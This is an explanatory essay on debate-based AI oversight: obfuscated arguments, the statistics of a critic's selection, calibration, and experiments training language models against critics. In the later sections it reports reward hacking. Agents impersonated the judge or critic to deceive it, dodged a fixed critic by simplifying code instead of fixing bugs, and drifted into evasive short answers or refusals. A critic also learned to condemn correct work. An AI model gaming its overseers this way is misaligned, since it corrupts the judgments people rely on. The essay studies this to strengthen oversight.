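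In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out for the physics debates, the largest disagreement at the lowest level was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect. They also noted that the honest debater in one iceberg problem would probably lose if the judge examined a particular claim, because the debater hadn't thought carefully enough about which sources would be available to support it.

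Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat a judge. The honest debater could explain that checking a short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is a good sign, while failing to find a factor means very little. In general, an opponent's failure to find a flaw is informative only if the opponent would probably have found the flaw if it existed. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that an argument is flawed, and the critic finds nothing. If the critic finds 95% of such flaws, the probability of a flaw falls to about 5%. If it finds only 1% of them, the probability stays just under 50%.

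### Why experts can't always give a shorter argument

An honest expert could avoid the problem by giving an argument short enough for the judge to check in full, but Barnes and Christiano think this is often impossible. An expert may be justified in being 90% confident in an answer because of concepts and instincts developed by working on many similar problems. To convince a layperson, the expert has to replace those instincts with explicit steps, and the argument can end up far longer than the reasoning that led to the answer.

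The same difficulty affects the obvious reply to a suspicious argument, a second debate about whether it has this deceptive form. The expert's reason may be that one approach to a physics problem feels clean and another feels likely to get messy. Debate conveys this kind of knowledge poorly, because people learn it by seeing patterns in many examples, not by reasoning step by step.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) formalizes the problem. It assumes that the AI debaters can answer some questions in one step that a human could check only through many smaller steps. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 AI steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a human can judge. If the critic knows which AI step is wrong, the agent has to expand only that one, so the debate covers about 2,000 steps instead of a million. But a dishonest agent can fill its answer with questions that neither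 side can answer and give a false reply to exactly one of them. The critic then can't tell which step to choose, so the debaters have to expand all 1,000, which brings the total back to about a million.

The 2024 analysis also proposes a partial defence. The critic can construct related problems of the same type, whose solutions it already knows, and ask the agent to solve them. If the agent cannot, the judge has a reason to doubt that the agent could have answered the original questions. The defence works for only some kinds of problem.

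### Small arguments and robust arguments

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search through it would expose any fatal problem. An argument can meet this condition if it is small enough to search thoroughly, or if it is robust, meaning that its conclusion is correct unless many of its claims are false.

Random checks work well on a robust argument because its conclusion is wrong only if many claims are false. Suppose an argument has 1,000 claims and a judge checks 20 of them at random. If the conclusion is wrong because of a single false claim, the judge has only a 2% chance of finding it. If the conclusion fails only when at least 200 claims are false, the judge finds at least one false claim in about 99% of the cases where the conclusion is wrong. But a sound argument of this type may still contain 100 false claims, so finding one doesn't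 justify rejecting the conclusion. The judge has to estimate how many claims are false, and can't do that from one example found by a critic.

This result greatly reduced what the researchers hoped debate could achieve. In the original theory, two debaters with unlimited computing power could settle every problem in PSPACE. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, Barnes and Christiano expect debate to settle only problems in a smaller class called MA, where one side can write out a complete proof of manageable length and the judge can check it with the help of random choices. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough.

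### The price of forgiving errors

A more lenient judge could let the critic contest any number of claims and rule against the agent only if more than a set number are false. Assuming the critic finds every false claim, the table compares the honest agent that dates the manuscript by majority with a dishonest agent that makes 21 claims, all of them necessary and exactly one of them false.

| False claims the judge forgives | Honest agent loses | Dishonest agent loses |
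|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 94% | 0% |
| 4 | 41% | 0% |
| 8 | 1.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0% |

If the judge forgives a single false claim, the dishonest agent escapes every time, but the honest agent barely benefits and is reasonably safe only once the judge forgives about eight. No limit in the table lets the judge both protect the honest agent and catch the dishonest one. A judge who knew how each argument worked could forgive ten errors in the honest agent's argument and none in the dishonest agent's, and would then reject each argument only when its conclusion failed.

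The agent cannot be the only source of information about which claims are essential, since a dishonest agent would say that its conclusion could survive an error in any one claim even when it could not. The critic can contest this by describing a situation in which one claim is false, all the others are true, and the conclusion fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues build their protocols around a formal condition of this kind, which limits how far small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can move the conclusion. The condition offers little help to an honest agent whose own conclusion depends on every claim. In the physics debates, an error in any one of many claims could have undermined the honest side's argument too.

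## Does the penalty depend on what the critic knows?

The critic defeats the manuscript's dating 99.1% of the time because it can recognise false inferences. Without that ability, it could still contest any of the 21 inferences, but the one it chose would be false only 20% of the time. Under the single-claim rule, the honest agent would then lose about 20% of the answers it got right. This smaller penalty comes from letting one claim decide the verdict, and it would be the same if that claim were picked at random.

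### A bet at the agent's stated odds

Suppose the critic can pay 0.20 for a ticket that pays 1 if a claim of its choice turns out to be false. This is a fair price for a claim that the agent holds at 80%. The critic gains 0.80 if the claim is false and loses 0.20 if it is true, so its average gain is

0.2 × 0.80 − 0.8 × 0.20 = 0

If the agent has already taken into account everything the critic knows, the critic averages zero however it picks claims, even if it always picks the strangest one. A critic that knows a claim is false gains 0.80 by betting against it. Between these extremes, the critic's average gain is the probability that the claim is false, given what the critic knows, minus 0.20. For example, if an article on bookbinding raises this probability to 35%, the critic gains an average of 0.15 per bet.

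Economists call this problem adverse selection. In Glosten and Milgrom's 1985 model, a dealer quotes share prices to traders, some of whom know more than the dealer does. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 90 or 110, one trader in five knows which, and the others buy or sell at random. When someone wants to buy, there is a 60% chance that the share is worth 110, so the dealer has to charge 102 to break even. By the same reasoning, the dealer can pay sellers only 98. The dealer recovers from uninformed traders what it loses to informed ones, but an agent facing a well-trained critic has no equivalent of the uninformed traders.

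### Why choosing from known data changes nothing

Bayesian statisticians start with a prior, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs before they see the data, and update it to a posterior. Philip Dawid pointed out in 1994 that this procedure seems to need no correction for selection. His reason, which Senn (2008) quotes in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, is that posteriors already take all the data into account, so "the posterior distribution of any quantity is the same" whether the analyst chose that quantity before or after looking at the data.

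Bayes' theorem shows how this applies to a critic. If *E* is the evidence available to the agent and the judge, then

P(true | *E*, contested) = P(true | *E*) × P(contested | *E*, true) / P(contested | *E*)

If the critic also has only *E*, it is equally likely to contest the claim whether the claim is true or false, so the fraction equals 1 and the claim stays at 80%.

The fraction is far smaller for a critic that recognises every false claim. Such a critic contests a given true inference with probability 0.8²⁰/21, against 1/21 for an inference whose truth is unknown. The ratio of these probabilities gives a fraction of 0.8²⁰, or 0.0115, which is why fewer than 1% of the contested inferences are true. The judge should treat the critic's choice as evidence because the critic has information that the judge lacks.

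Senn illustrated Dawid's argument with simulated tests of ten drugs at a time. The drugs' true effects had a variance of 1 and the measurement noise had a variance of 4, so the best estimate of a true effect was one fifth of the measured effect. He compared 500 drugs chosen at random with 500 that each had the highest measurement in their group of ten. The second set had higher measurements, but a given measurement implied the same true effect in both sets. The fitted slopes of true effect against measured effect were 0.19 and 0.20, close to the theoretical 0.2.

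This seems odd because people expect the winner of a contest to have been lucky. Senn (2013), in *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, explains that the prior already allows for the luck. Someone who knows the exact distribution of true effects knows as much about it as if they had seen thousands of drugs tested in enormous samples, so nine more measurements add nothing to that knowledge.

The other measurements do matter if the drugs belong to a chemical family whose average effect is uncertain. In one of Senn's examples, a drug's measured effect is 3 and the others in its family average 1. If the drugs' effects are unrelated, the best estimate for this drug is 2. If the family has 100 drugs that all share the same true effect, Senn's formula gives about 1.01. But once the statistician has used all 100 measurements, knowing that this one was the highest doesn't change the estimate.

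### Where the Bayesian argument fails

The argument depends on how the selected cases arose. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) compares two situations at a company that runs experiments on changes to its products. If the company tests many different changes, each with its own true effect, and launches the successful ones, a Bayesian with a good prior needs no correction to estimate their effects. If it tests a single change many times and keeps only the experiments that pass, a correction is necessary, because the true effect stays fixed while the company discards unfavourable measurements of it.

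Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, shows how large the difference can be. Students' true abilities have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a test measures them with noise of the same variance. Colleges admit everyone who scores above 0. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should estimate the student's ability at 0.5. A schoolteacher must predict a particular student's ability, but may use only a score high enough for admission. If that score is 1, the estimate is only 0.10, because even a weak student would eventually produce a passing score.

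A critic could mislead the judge by running an unreliable checker on the same claim repeatedly. Suppose the checker rejects a true claim 5% of the time, at random. In ten runs, it has about a 40% chance of rejecting the claim at least once. If the critic shows the judge only a run that rejected the claim, the judge will greatly overestimate the chance that the claim is false.

The argument also fails when the prior is poor. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 quantities, selected the 932 with the most extreme measurements, and calculated a range for each that should contain the true value 95% of the time. With the correct prior, the ranges contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected quantities. With a flat prior, which treats every value as equally plausible, the ranges contained the true value for 95.1% of all the quantities but only 65.4% of the selected ones. In a comment on Senn's 2013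 article, Dawid warned that selection can make conclusions far more sensitive to the choice of prior.

Some statisticians would correct for selection even when the prior is right. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection: Fact or Fiction?*, proposes conditioning on the fact that the data passed the selection rule, which changes the posterior. Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian selective inference*, also favour a correction. In their simulation, ordinary Bayesian ranges contained the true value at the right rate on average over all true values, but much less often than they should have when the true value was small and selection was therefore unlikely.

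The disagreement is partly about what the statistician wants to guarantee. A judge with a good prior about agents in general can be right on average across them but consistently unfair to one.

### How much a little information can achieve

Most critics fall somewhere between knowing nothing extra and knowing every answer. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit on how far selection can distort a result, based on how much information goes into the choice. They imagine an analyst who calculates many estimates from a dataset and reports one:

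|E[*φ*ₜ − *μ*ₜ]| ≤ *σ*√(2*I*)

Here *φ*ₜ is the reported estimate, *μ*ₜ is what it would average over many fresh datasets, and *σ* measures how noisy the estimates are. *I* is the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, or how much one reveals about the other. It is zero if the analyst chooses without regard to how the estimates came out.

For true-or-false claims, *φ* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and *μ* is the claim's true probability. Because *σ* = ½ works for any quantity between 0 and 1, the limit becomes √(*I*/2). If the critic's choice carries 0.02 nats of information about which claims are true (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), contested claims can be at most 10 percentage points less accurate than their probabilities imply. Learning whether a claim with an 80% probability of being true is in fact true provides 0.50 nats, 25 times as much.

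The formula does not include the number of claims, so a critic whose choice carries 0.02 nats of information can create a gap of at most 10 points, even with a million claims to choose from. Long arguments are vulnerable because they give a critic with some ability to recognise errors more chances to use it, which makes its choice more informative.

The limit is useless for a critic that knows every answer. If the critic picks at random among the false inferences about the manuscript, its choice carries 1.69 nats of information, and the formula allows a gap of up to 92 points. But the gap can't exceed 80 points anyway, because accuracy can't fall below zero. The actual gap is 79 points.

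A critic can also study the answer closely without learning anything about where the errors are. Russo and Zou give the example of a biologist who measures many biological markers and reports the average of the one that varies most. This choice depends heavily on the data. But if the measurements are normally distributed, their variability is independent of the error in their average, so the reported average is unbiased. Similarly, a critic that always contests the agent's longest claim gains no advantage if length is unrelated to error.

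Selection causes the most bias when the analyst reports the highest of many estimates that are pure noise. With 1,000 such estimates, Russo and Zou's formula limits the bias to 3.7 standard deviations, and the actual bias approaches the limit as the number of estimates grows. Picking at random from the ten highest reduces the limit to 3.0. The bias also shrinks when one estimate really does stand out, because the analyst would then choose it in almost any dataset and noise has little effect on the choice.

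### Correct on average but wrong in parts

Russo and Zou's formula compares each claim with its own true probability, which may differ from the one the agent states. Suppose the agent states 80% for all its claims. Half come from a reliable method and are true 90% of the time, and the other half come from a weaker method and are true 70% of the time. The agent is calibrated, because 80% of its claims are true. A critic that can tell the methods apart will contest only the weaker half and win 30% of the time instead of 20%. At the agent's stated odds, the critic gains 0.10 per bet on average without knowing whether any particular claim is true.

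Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found a larger split in real data. They estimated how likely a small language model's answers were to be correct, and calibrated the estimates within each topic. For computer security questions with estimates between 70% and 80%, the average estimate was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning, compared with 90.6% in the remaining cases.

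A critic that had read the reasoning could therefore win half of its challenges without knowing anything about computer security. The exact split is uncertain because the groups are small, with 53 answers in the more accurate one and, judging by the percentages, 34 in the other. But the pattern also appears in other topics. Fedorova and colleagues used an AI model to label features of the reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. When they corrected the estimates for these features as well as for topic, the Brier score fell by 4.5% to 15.0% on four sets of questions.

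The corrections were made after training, and the scores were never used to reward the model. It therefore had no incentive to hide uncertainty, unlike an agent that loses reward whenever a critic spots hesitation in its reasoning.

### Calibration for every group in a class

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced a stronger standard, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They were concerned about lenders and other institutions that make accurate predictions for a community as a whole but ignore differences within it. A lender could give everyone in a poor neighbourhood the same low probability of repaying a loan. That prediction would be calibrated for the neighbourhood but unfair to the residents who are likely to repay.

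Multicalibration is defined for a collection of groups, which may overlap. A predictor is multicalibrated to within *α* if, for every group and every probability *v*, the members that receive the prediction *v* have an average true probability within *α* of *v*. (The formal definition allows a few exceptions.) A critic's selection rule defines a group, such as claims whose supporting reasoning includes expressions of doubt. Multicalibration is therefore calibration that holds under every selection rule in a chosen class.

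The class can't include every possible rule, because "contest the false claims" is also a rule. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who, a year in advance, gives each of ten winter days in a city an 80% chance of rain. It rains on eight of them. The mayor complains that the forecast was too gloomy for the two sunny days, but nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny, so the forecaster did nothing wrong. A critic that looks up the answers to pick out the agent's false claims is making the same unfair complaint.

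The usual way to achieve multicalibration is to find a group where a stated probability doesn't match the observed frequency, move the prediction for those cases to the correct value, and repeat. Each correction improves the Brier score. Changing the agent's 80% claims to 90% and 70%, for example, reduces its average penalty from 0.16 to 0.15. The penalty can't fall below zero, so the process eventually stops. The corrections therefore reduce accuracy by almost nothing, and often improve it.

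Multicalibration requires more data than ordinary calibration if the collection of groups grows as the permitted error *ε* shrinks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that the number of examples needed in that case is roughly proportional to 1/*ε*³. Ordinary calibration needs only about 1/*ε*², as does multicalibration for a fixed number of groups. The best method in 2017 needed about 1/*ε*⁷ by the same measure.

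This measure weights the error in each group by the group's size. A critic that contests one inference in 21 selects about 5% of the claims, so keeping the gap in that group below 10 points requires an overall error of less than 1/210. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, reaching that error takes about 44,000 examples at the rate for ordinary calibration and 9.3 million at the rate for multicalibration. Every example needs a known answer, which supervisors lack for the hardest tasks.

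The computing time depends on how hard it is to find a group with a mismatch. The general method of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues checks every group, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. They proved that finding mismatches faster is as hard as weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance when no available rule fits them perfectly. Computer scientists consider that task very difficult in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time must grow at least as fast as some power of the number of groups.

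### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

Many claims an AI system makes involve no chance. A program either returns the right value or it doesn't, and a statement about prime numbers is either true or false. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) explain in *Outcome Indistinguishability* what probabilities can mean in such cases. Suppose half the cases in a set are certain to have one outcome and half are certain to have the other, but no efficient procedure can tell them apart better than guessing. A forecaster with limited computing power can then do no better than assign 50% to each case.

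Outcome indistinguishability turns this idea into a test. An examiner receives a case with its real outcome, or the same kind of case with an outcome drawn at random according to the forecaster's stated probability. The forecaster passes if, for every test *A* in a given class,

|P(*A* accepts a real outcome) − P(*A* accepts a simulated outcome)| ≤ *ε*

An agent that assigns 80% to every claim in a mixture of 90% and 70% claims fails if the class includes a test that separates claims by the method that produced them. That test would detect that claims from the weaker method are false more often in reality than in the simulation.

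Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access, using the example of a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years. The same levels apply to a critic.

- The board sees only patients and outcomes, as a critic would if it saw claims without the agent's probabilities.
- The board also sees the prediction for each patient. At this level, outcome indistinguishability is essentially equivalent to multicalibration.
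- The board can ask the program about any patient it likes, including invented ones. A critic at this level could question the agent about related claims.
- The board can read the program's code, as a critic could if it had the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves.

Meeting the standard takes a much larger predictor when the examiner has stronger access. At the lower two levels, the size of a sufficient predictor grows in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/*ε*². At the level where the examiner can ask its own questions, the construction by Dwork and colleagues multiplies the size of the tests by *q* raised to a power of order 1/*ε*², where *q* is the number of questions. For an error of 0.1, that power is of the order of 100. They also proved, under plausible assumptions, that no construction can keep the predictor's size at the top two levels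 polynomial in both the size of the tests and 1/*ε*.

The standard protects a forecaster only against tests in the class, and a critic with more computing power may use a test outside it. Such differences in computing power also limit the Bayesian argument, which assumes that everyone can work out all the consequences of the evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the idea to the critic's probabilities in prover-estimator debate, where the agent must be unable to distinguish those probabilities from the truth.

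### Separating the agent's fault from the critic's knowledge

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who finds a group that did better than predicted. The predictor may have missed something, or the group may have been lucky. They consider the predictor at fault if it could have identified the group efficiently from the data it had.

This test divides a critic's success into two parts. For each contested claim, let *q* be the stated probability and *a* the outcome, as in the Brier score, and let *r* be the best probability the agent could feasibly have reached with its own evidence. Then

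*q* − *a* = (*q* − *r*) + (*r* − *a*)

The agent is responsible for the average of *q* − *r* over the contested claims, while the average of *r* − *a* comes from what the critic knew and the agent could not have known.

Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims, all stated with 80% confidence, but ten are 90% likely to be true and ten are 70% likely. The agent could have told the two groups apart. The table shows how often each of three critics contests a false claim and what accounts for the excess over 20%.

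| What the critic can recognise | Contested claims that are false | Due to the agent's fault | Due to the critic's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Which claims are the weaker ones | 30% | 10 points | 0 points |
| Which claims are false | 99% | about 5 points | about 74 points |

The critic that knows every answer wins far more often, but its wins reveal less about the agent. About a quarter of the false claims it contests come from the group that the agent was too cautious about, so the agent's fault accounts for only 5 points. Correcting all the stated probabilities would remove the less informed critic's advantage entirely, but under the single-claim rule the fully informed critic would still win 99% of the time.

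In practice, *r* is the hardest quantity to establish because it depends on how much work the agent should have done. In the debate over the pull request, the outcome depended on which version of a library the live system was running. If the agent could have looked this up in a few seconds, stating 80% was careless, even if 80% of such claims are true. If the critic alone had access to the live system, 80% may have been the best the agent could do.

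## What happens when models are trained against a critic?

Researchers have trained language models against critics to write biographies, computer code and solutions to mathematics problems. These tasks have checkable answers, so the researchers could measure whether the critic was right and whether the agent improved. None of the experiments measured a calibrated agent with redundant support, like the one that dates the manuscript, but they show how agents change what they write when a critic can take away their reward.

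An honest agent with a correct conclusion can lose to a critic in two ways. The critic may find a real error that doesn't affect the conclusion. This kind of loss comes from the rule that decides the verdict, so it would continue even with a perfect judge. The critic may also persuade the judge that a true claim is false. That loss comes from the judge's mistake, and it can happen even to an agent that makes no errors.

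### One contested fact per biography

In the biography experiments in *RLAC*, the agent writes ten versions of each biography, and the critic contests one fact in each. The validator first checks that the biography states this fact, so that the critic can't invent a claim and then refute it. The validator then looks the fact up in Wikipedia. Training makes the agent more likely to write the versions that survive and less likely to write the ones that fail. The critic also trains on which of its objections succeeded.

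With a good enough critic, this is the same as rewarding only biographies in which every fact is true. Give each claim a score *R* of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

Reward for a text with no false claims = *R*₁ × *R*₂ × … × *R*ₙ = min(*R*₁, *R*₂, …, *R*ₙ)

If each true claim scores 1 and each false claim scores 0, the product and the minimum of the scores are both 1 when every claim is true and 0 otherwise. The critic gains by finding a claim that scores 0, so a perfect critic always finds the minimum. A text with nine true claims and one false one has an average score of 0.9 and a minimum of 0.

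In the largest test, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote eight-sentence biographies. Training against the critic raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training on a check of every fact raised it to 86.7%, but needed about 439,000 checks, compared with 77,000 for the critic. Training with a reward model that scored the whole text without looking anything up raised it to only 72.3%.

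The average biography went from 22.5 correct claims and 12.0 false ones to 24.3 correct and 3.0 false, about a fifth fewer claims in total. If the errors are independent, a perfect critic would still find at least one false claim in 96% of the improved biographies.

A perfect critic might also have been useless at the start of training. The method worked partly because the actual critic missed most errors. Each biography had 34 or 35 facts, and a third of them were false. If the errors were independent, fewer than one biography in a million would have passed a perfect critic. All ten versions would nearly always have failed, leaving the training program with no winner to learn from.

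The researchers also tested a frozen critic, which was not trained, with a smaller agent of 4 billion parameters. The agent's biographies started with 19.6 correct facts and 12.1 false ones. They ended with 17.8 correct and 3.8 false against the frozen critic, compared with 21.6 correct and 4.8 false against a critic that trained alongside the agent. The share of correct facts was slightly higher with the frozen critic (82.5% compared with 81.7%), so judging by that share alone would favor the frozen critic, even though the biographies it led to contained fewer facts.

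The frozen critic kept raising the same kinds of objections, and the agent learned to avoid them. Late in training, the validator upheld about 81% of the facts the frozen critic contested, compared with about 60% of those the trained critic contested. The same thing happened with code, where the critic proposes a test it expects the program to fail. The share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The agent avoided detection partly by writing simpler or shorter programs instead of fixing bugs.

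These results give only limited reassurance about thin answers. The prompt fixed the number of sentences, so the agent could make its biographies vaguer but could not easily make them much shorter. A biography also has no conclusion for its facts to support, and a wrong birth year is a defect in itself that deserves some penalty.

A biography was unlikely to lose because of an error the critic had invented, since the validator checked Wikipedia and ignored how persuasive the critic was. When the researchers replaced the validator's rulings with random ones, the share of correct facts ended at 60.7%, slightly below its starting value. In the code experiments, the validator compared each program's output with that of a model-written solution. Those solutions were 99.7% accurate, so a correct program could occasionally lose because the reference was wrong.

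### Rewarding only answers without a false claim

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with a reward that closely matches what a perfect critic would produce, though they used no critic. An AI checker divided each long answer into claims and compared them with reference documents. The agent received 1 if the documents supported every claim and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for bad formatting and for answers with little information.

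The table compares the average number of true and false claims per answer before and after training. For Wang and colleagues, the number of true claims is the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct. Their figures are for the version of their method that they adopted for later experiments.

| Task and reward | True claims, before → after | False claims, before → after |
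|---|---|---|
| Biographies, trained critic, larger model (*RLAC*) | 22.5 → 24.3 | 12.0 → 3.0 |
| Biographies, trained critic, smaller model (*RLAC*) | 19.6 → 21.6 | 12.1 → 4.8 |
| Biographies, frozen critic, smaller model (*RLAC*) | 19.6 → 17.8 | 12.1 → 3.8 |
| Biographies, all claims must be supported (Wang and colleagues) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Open-ended questions, all claims must be supported (Wang and colleagues) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
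| Questions about a document, all claims must be supported (Wang and colleagues) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

Training removed mainly false claims from the biographies, where most of the agent's claims had been false. On the open-ended questions, 90% of its claims had been true, and the average answer lost six true claims and two false ones. Answers to the questions about a document also lost about three true claims for every false one. Training therefore removed the most true claims where the agent had been most reliable.

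After training, the agent also refused to answer about 30% of the biography questions, and the evaluation counted each refusal as a fully correct answer. Training increased refusals much faster than it increased knowledge. On short trivia questions, one model's rate of wrong answers fell sharply in the first 40 steps, while its rate of right answers rose only slightly until later.

Shorter answers do better because training compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the ones with higher rewards. Suppose half of an agent's drafts make 5 claims and the other half make 20, and each claim has a 90% chance of being true. About 59% of the short drafts contain no false claim, compared with 12% of the long ones, so 83% of the rewarded drafts are short. The agent learns to write short answers even though its claims are just as reliable in long ones. A similar cut, from 21 inferences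 to 13, would make the dating of the manuscript wrong roughly seven times as often.

Answers to the open-ended questions also give some evidence that errors cluster. Before training, the agent made an average of 22.6 claims per answer. If each claim had independently had an 89.9% chance of being true, about 9% of answers would have contained no false claims. The actual figure was 38%. False claims may have been concentrated in answers on unfamiliar topics, although differences in answer length could explain some of the gap. Such clustering lowers the penalty on an honest agent.

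Wang and colleagues described the short answers as an evasive strategy and tried two further remedies. The first rewarded the agent when an AI judge rated its answer more informative than the original, untrained model's. This did not meaningfully increase the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many false statements that the judge rated the shorter ones higher. The second rewarded the agent for making as many claims as the original model. The answers became longer late in training but were the least accurate of any version on all three tests.

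### Keeping detail, padding and hedging

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, also used an all-or-nothing reward. Their models received 1 if a checker found no contradiction between the answer and documents from the web, and 0 otherwise. For the larger of the two models, the rate of false claims in long answers fell by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed nearly the same.

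Several differences could explain why this agent did not become brief. Chen and colleagues penalised the agent for drifting too far from the original model, a safeguard that Wang and colleagues had removed. They also stopped training if performance on any general test fell by more than 10%. Their checker looked for contradictions, whereas Wang and colleagues' checker rejected any claim without support. Under that stricter standard, an agent has to leave out true statements that the documents don't mention.

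In this experiment, scores on a test of general chat quality fell by 22.8% when the agent was rewarded for the share of its claims that were true, and by only 1.4% when the reward was all-or-nothing. The share-based reward did more damage even though it seems gentler, since a single error lowers it only slightly.

An agent can raise its share of true claims by adding safe but irrelevant ones. If 8 of its 10 claims are true and it adds 10 obvious truths, the share rises from 80% to 90%. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding only the share of correct claims raised that share by 24.7 percentage points and made the answers more detailed. But a judge preferred the new answers in only 43.5% of comparisons, because some of the facts had little to do with the question. Under another version of the reward, the agent added so many general statements that the judge preferred its answers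 in only 36.9% of comparisons.

Padding does not help an agent against a critic under the single-claim rule, because the critic can still contest the false claims. The agent has to remove them, correct them or make them too vague to refute. Vagueness is a particular problem in image descriptions, where a model can write that a chair is "possibly" red, or that it is red or brown.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) deals with this problem in training a model to write long image captions. An AI judge compares each caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, and checks each one against the image. It counts a hedge as an error if the image supports a definite claim. The training program also counts phrases such as "might be" and "A or B", and reduces the reward if there are too many:

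Adjusted reward = reward × exp(−*c* × max(0, *n* − *f*))

Here *n* is the number of ambiguous phrases, *f* is the number allowed for a caption of that length, and *c* sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers blocked hedging from the start, so their results do not show how much the agent would have hedged otherwise. The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the image is unclear. A calibrated agent describing a blurred photograph would receive the same penalty as one using vague language to avoid making a definite claim.

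The captions also show that an agent can learn to be brief even when the critic doesn't attack single claims. When a judge gave each caption one overall score from 0 to 10, the agent quickly learned to write much shorter captions. It made fewer false claims but omitted more of what was in the image. Rewards based on individual differences reduced this problem, especially when the agent's errors were compared with those in the reference caption. That version gave the agent a reason to add details that the reference had got wrong.

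### Mathematics with a verdict on the final answer

Kenton and colleagues had the judge rule only on the final answer to each mathematics problem, so harmless errors in the reasoning should not matter. On problems it had not trained on, the agent trained with a critic peaked at 74.7% correct, compared with 72.6% for an agent trained with the same judge but no critic and 77.3% for one trained with the true answers as its reward. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. These figures combine four training runs with a critic, three without one, and one with the true answers. The researchers warn that their statistics overstate the certainty of the comparison by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

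The critic helped more later in training. Without a critic, the agent's accuracy fell after its peak as it learned to deceive the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text impersonating the judge or the critic. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the agent did not develop these tricks and stayed close to its peak accuracy, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

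The critic learned to raise two main kinds of objection. It pointed out steps that the agent really had skipped or failed to justify, and the judge found these objections convincing. It also objected to ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Objections about ambiguity rarely won most of the judge's eight votes, but they sometimes won a few. If an objection turns two votes against a correct answer, the agent's reward falls from 1 to 0.75.

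A skipped step can therefore reduce an honest agent's reward even when the verdict is supposed to depend only on the final answer. A judge that cannot solve the problem uses the quality of the reasoning as part of its evidence about the answer. Kenton and colleagues note that a judge that finds a flaw in the reasoning may have to work out the answer independently, which is much harder than confirming that a step is wrong.

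Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth. A perfect judge scores 1, and one who guesses scores about 0. The coefficient stayed stable for much longer with a critic than without one, but it combines wrongly rejected answers with wrongly accepted ones, so the experiment does not provide an honest-rejection rate.

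In preliminary runs with no limit on length, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. The agent normally solves at least about two thirds of these problems, so most of those wins were probably against correct answers. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words restored the balance between critic and agent, but also made it harder for the critic to explain a subtle error.

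Instructions had much less effect than rewards. One prompt told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and behaved the same as a critic told to make the strongest case against the agent. The agent also learned to ignore instructions to give wrong answers, and reached roughly its usual accuracy.

### Persuading the judge of errors that aren't there

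In the propose-critique-decide runs of July 2026, an honest agent lost for the second reason, because the judge accepted a false objection. A proposer solves a competition mathematics problem, a critic responds, and a judge decides whether to accept the solution. In the longer version, the proposer replies and the critic makes a final statement. The proposer and critic were copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, and in the main runs the judge was a weaker 8-billion-parameter model.

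In the longer version, the judge's accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, whether or not it contained an error. Sometimes it agreed with the proposer at first, then declared the solution wrong in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. A stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but the change was slower and less extreme.

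The proposer's solutions nevertheless kept improving. With the weaker judge, they ended up more accurate than those of a proposer trained without a critic, but less accurate than those of one trained on the true answers. These results come from a single random seed, so another run might turn out differently.

The training method helps explain how this is possible. For each problem, the program generated eight debates and subtracted the proposer's average reward from its reward in each one. Suppose four solutions are correct and four are wrong, and the judge accepts correct ones 10% of the time and wrong ones 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.055, so a correct solution scores 0.045 above average and a wrong one 0.045 below. So the proposer learns to prefer correct solutions even though it loses 90% of the time when it is right.

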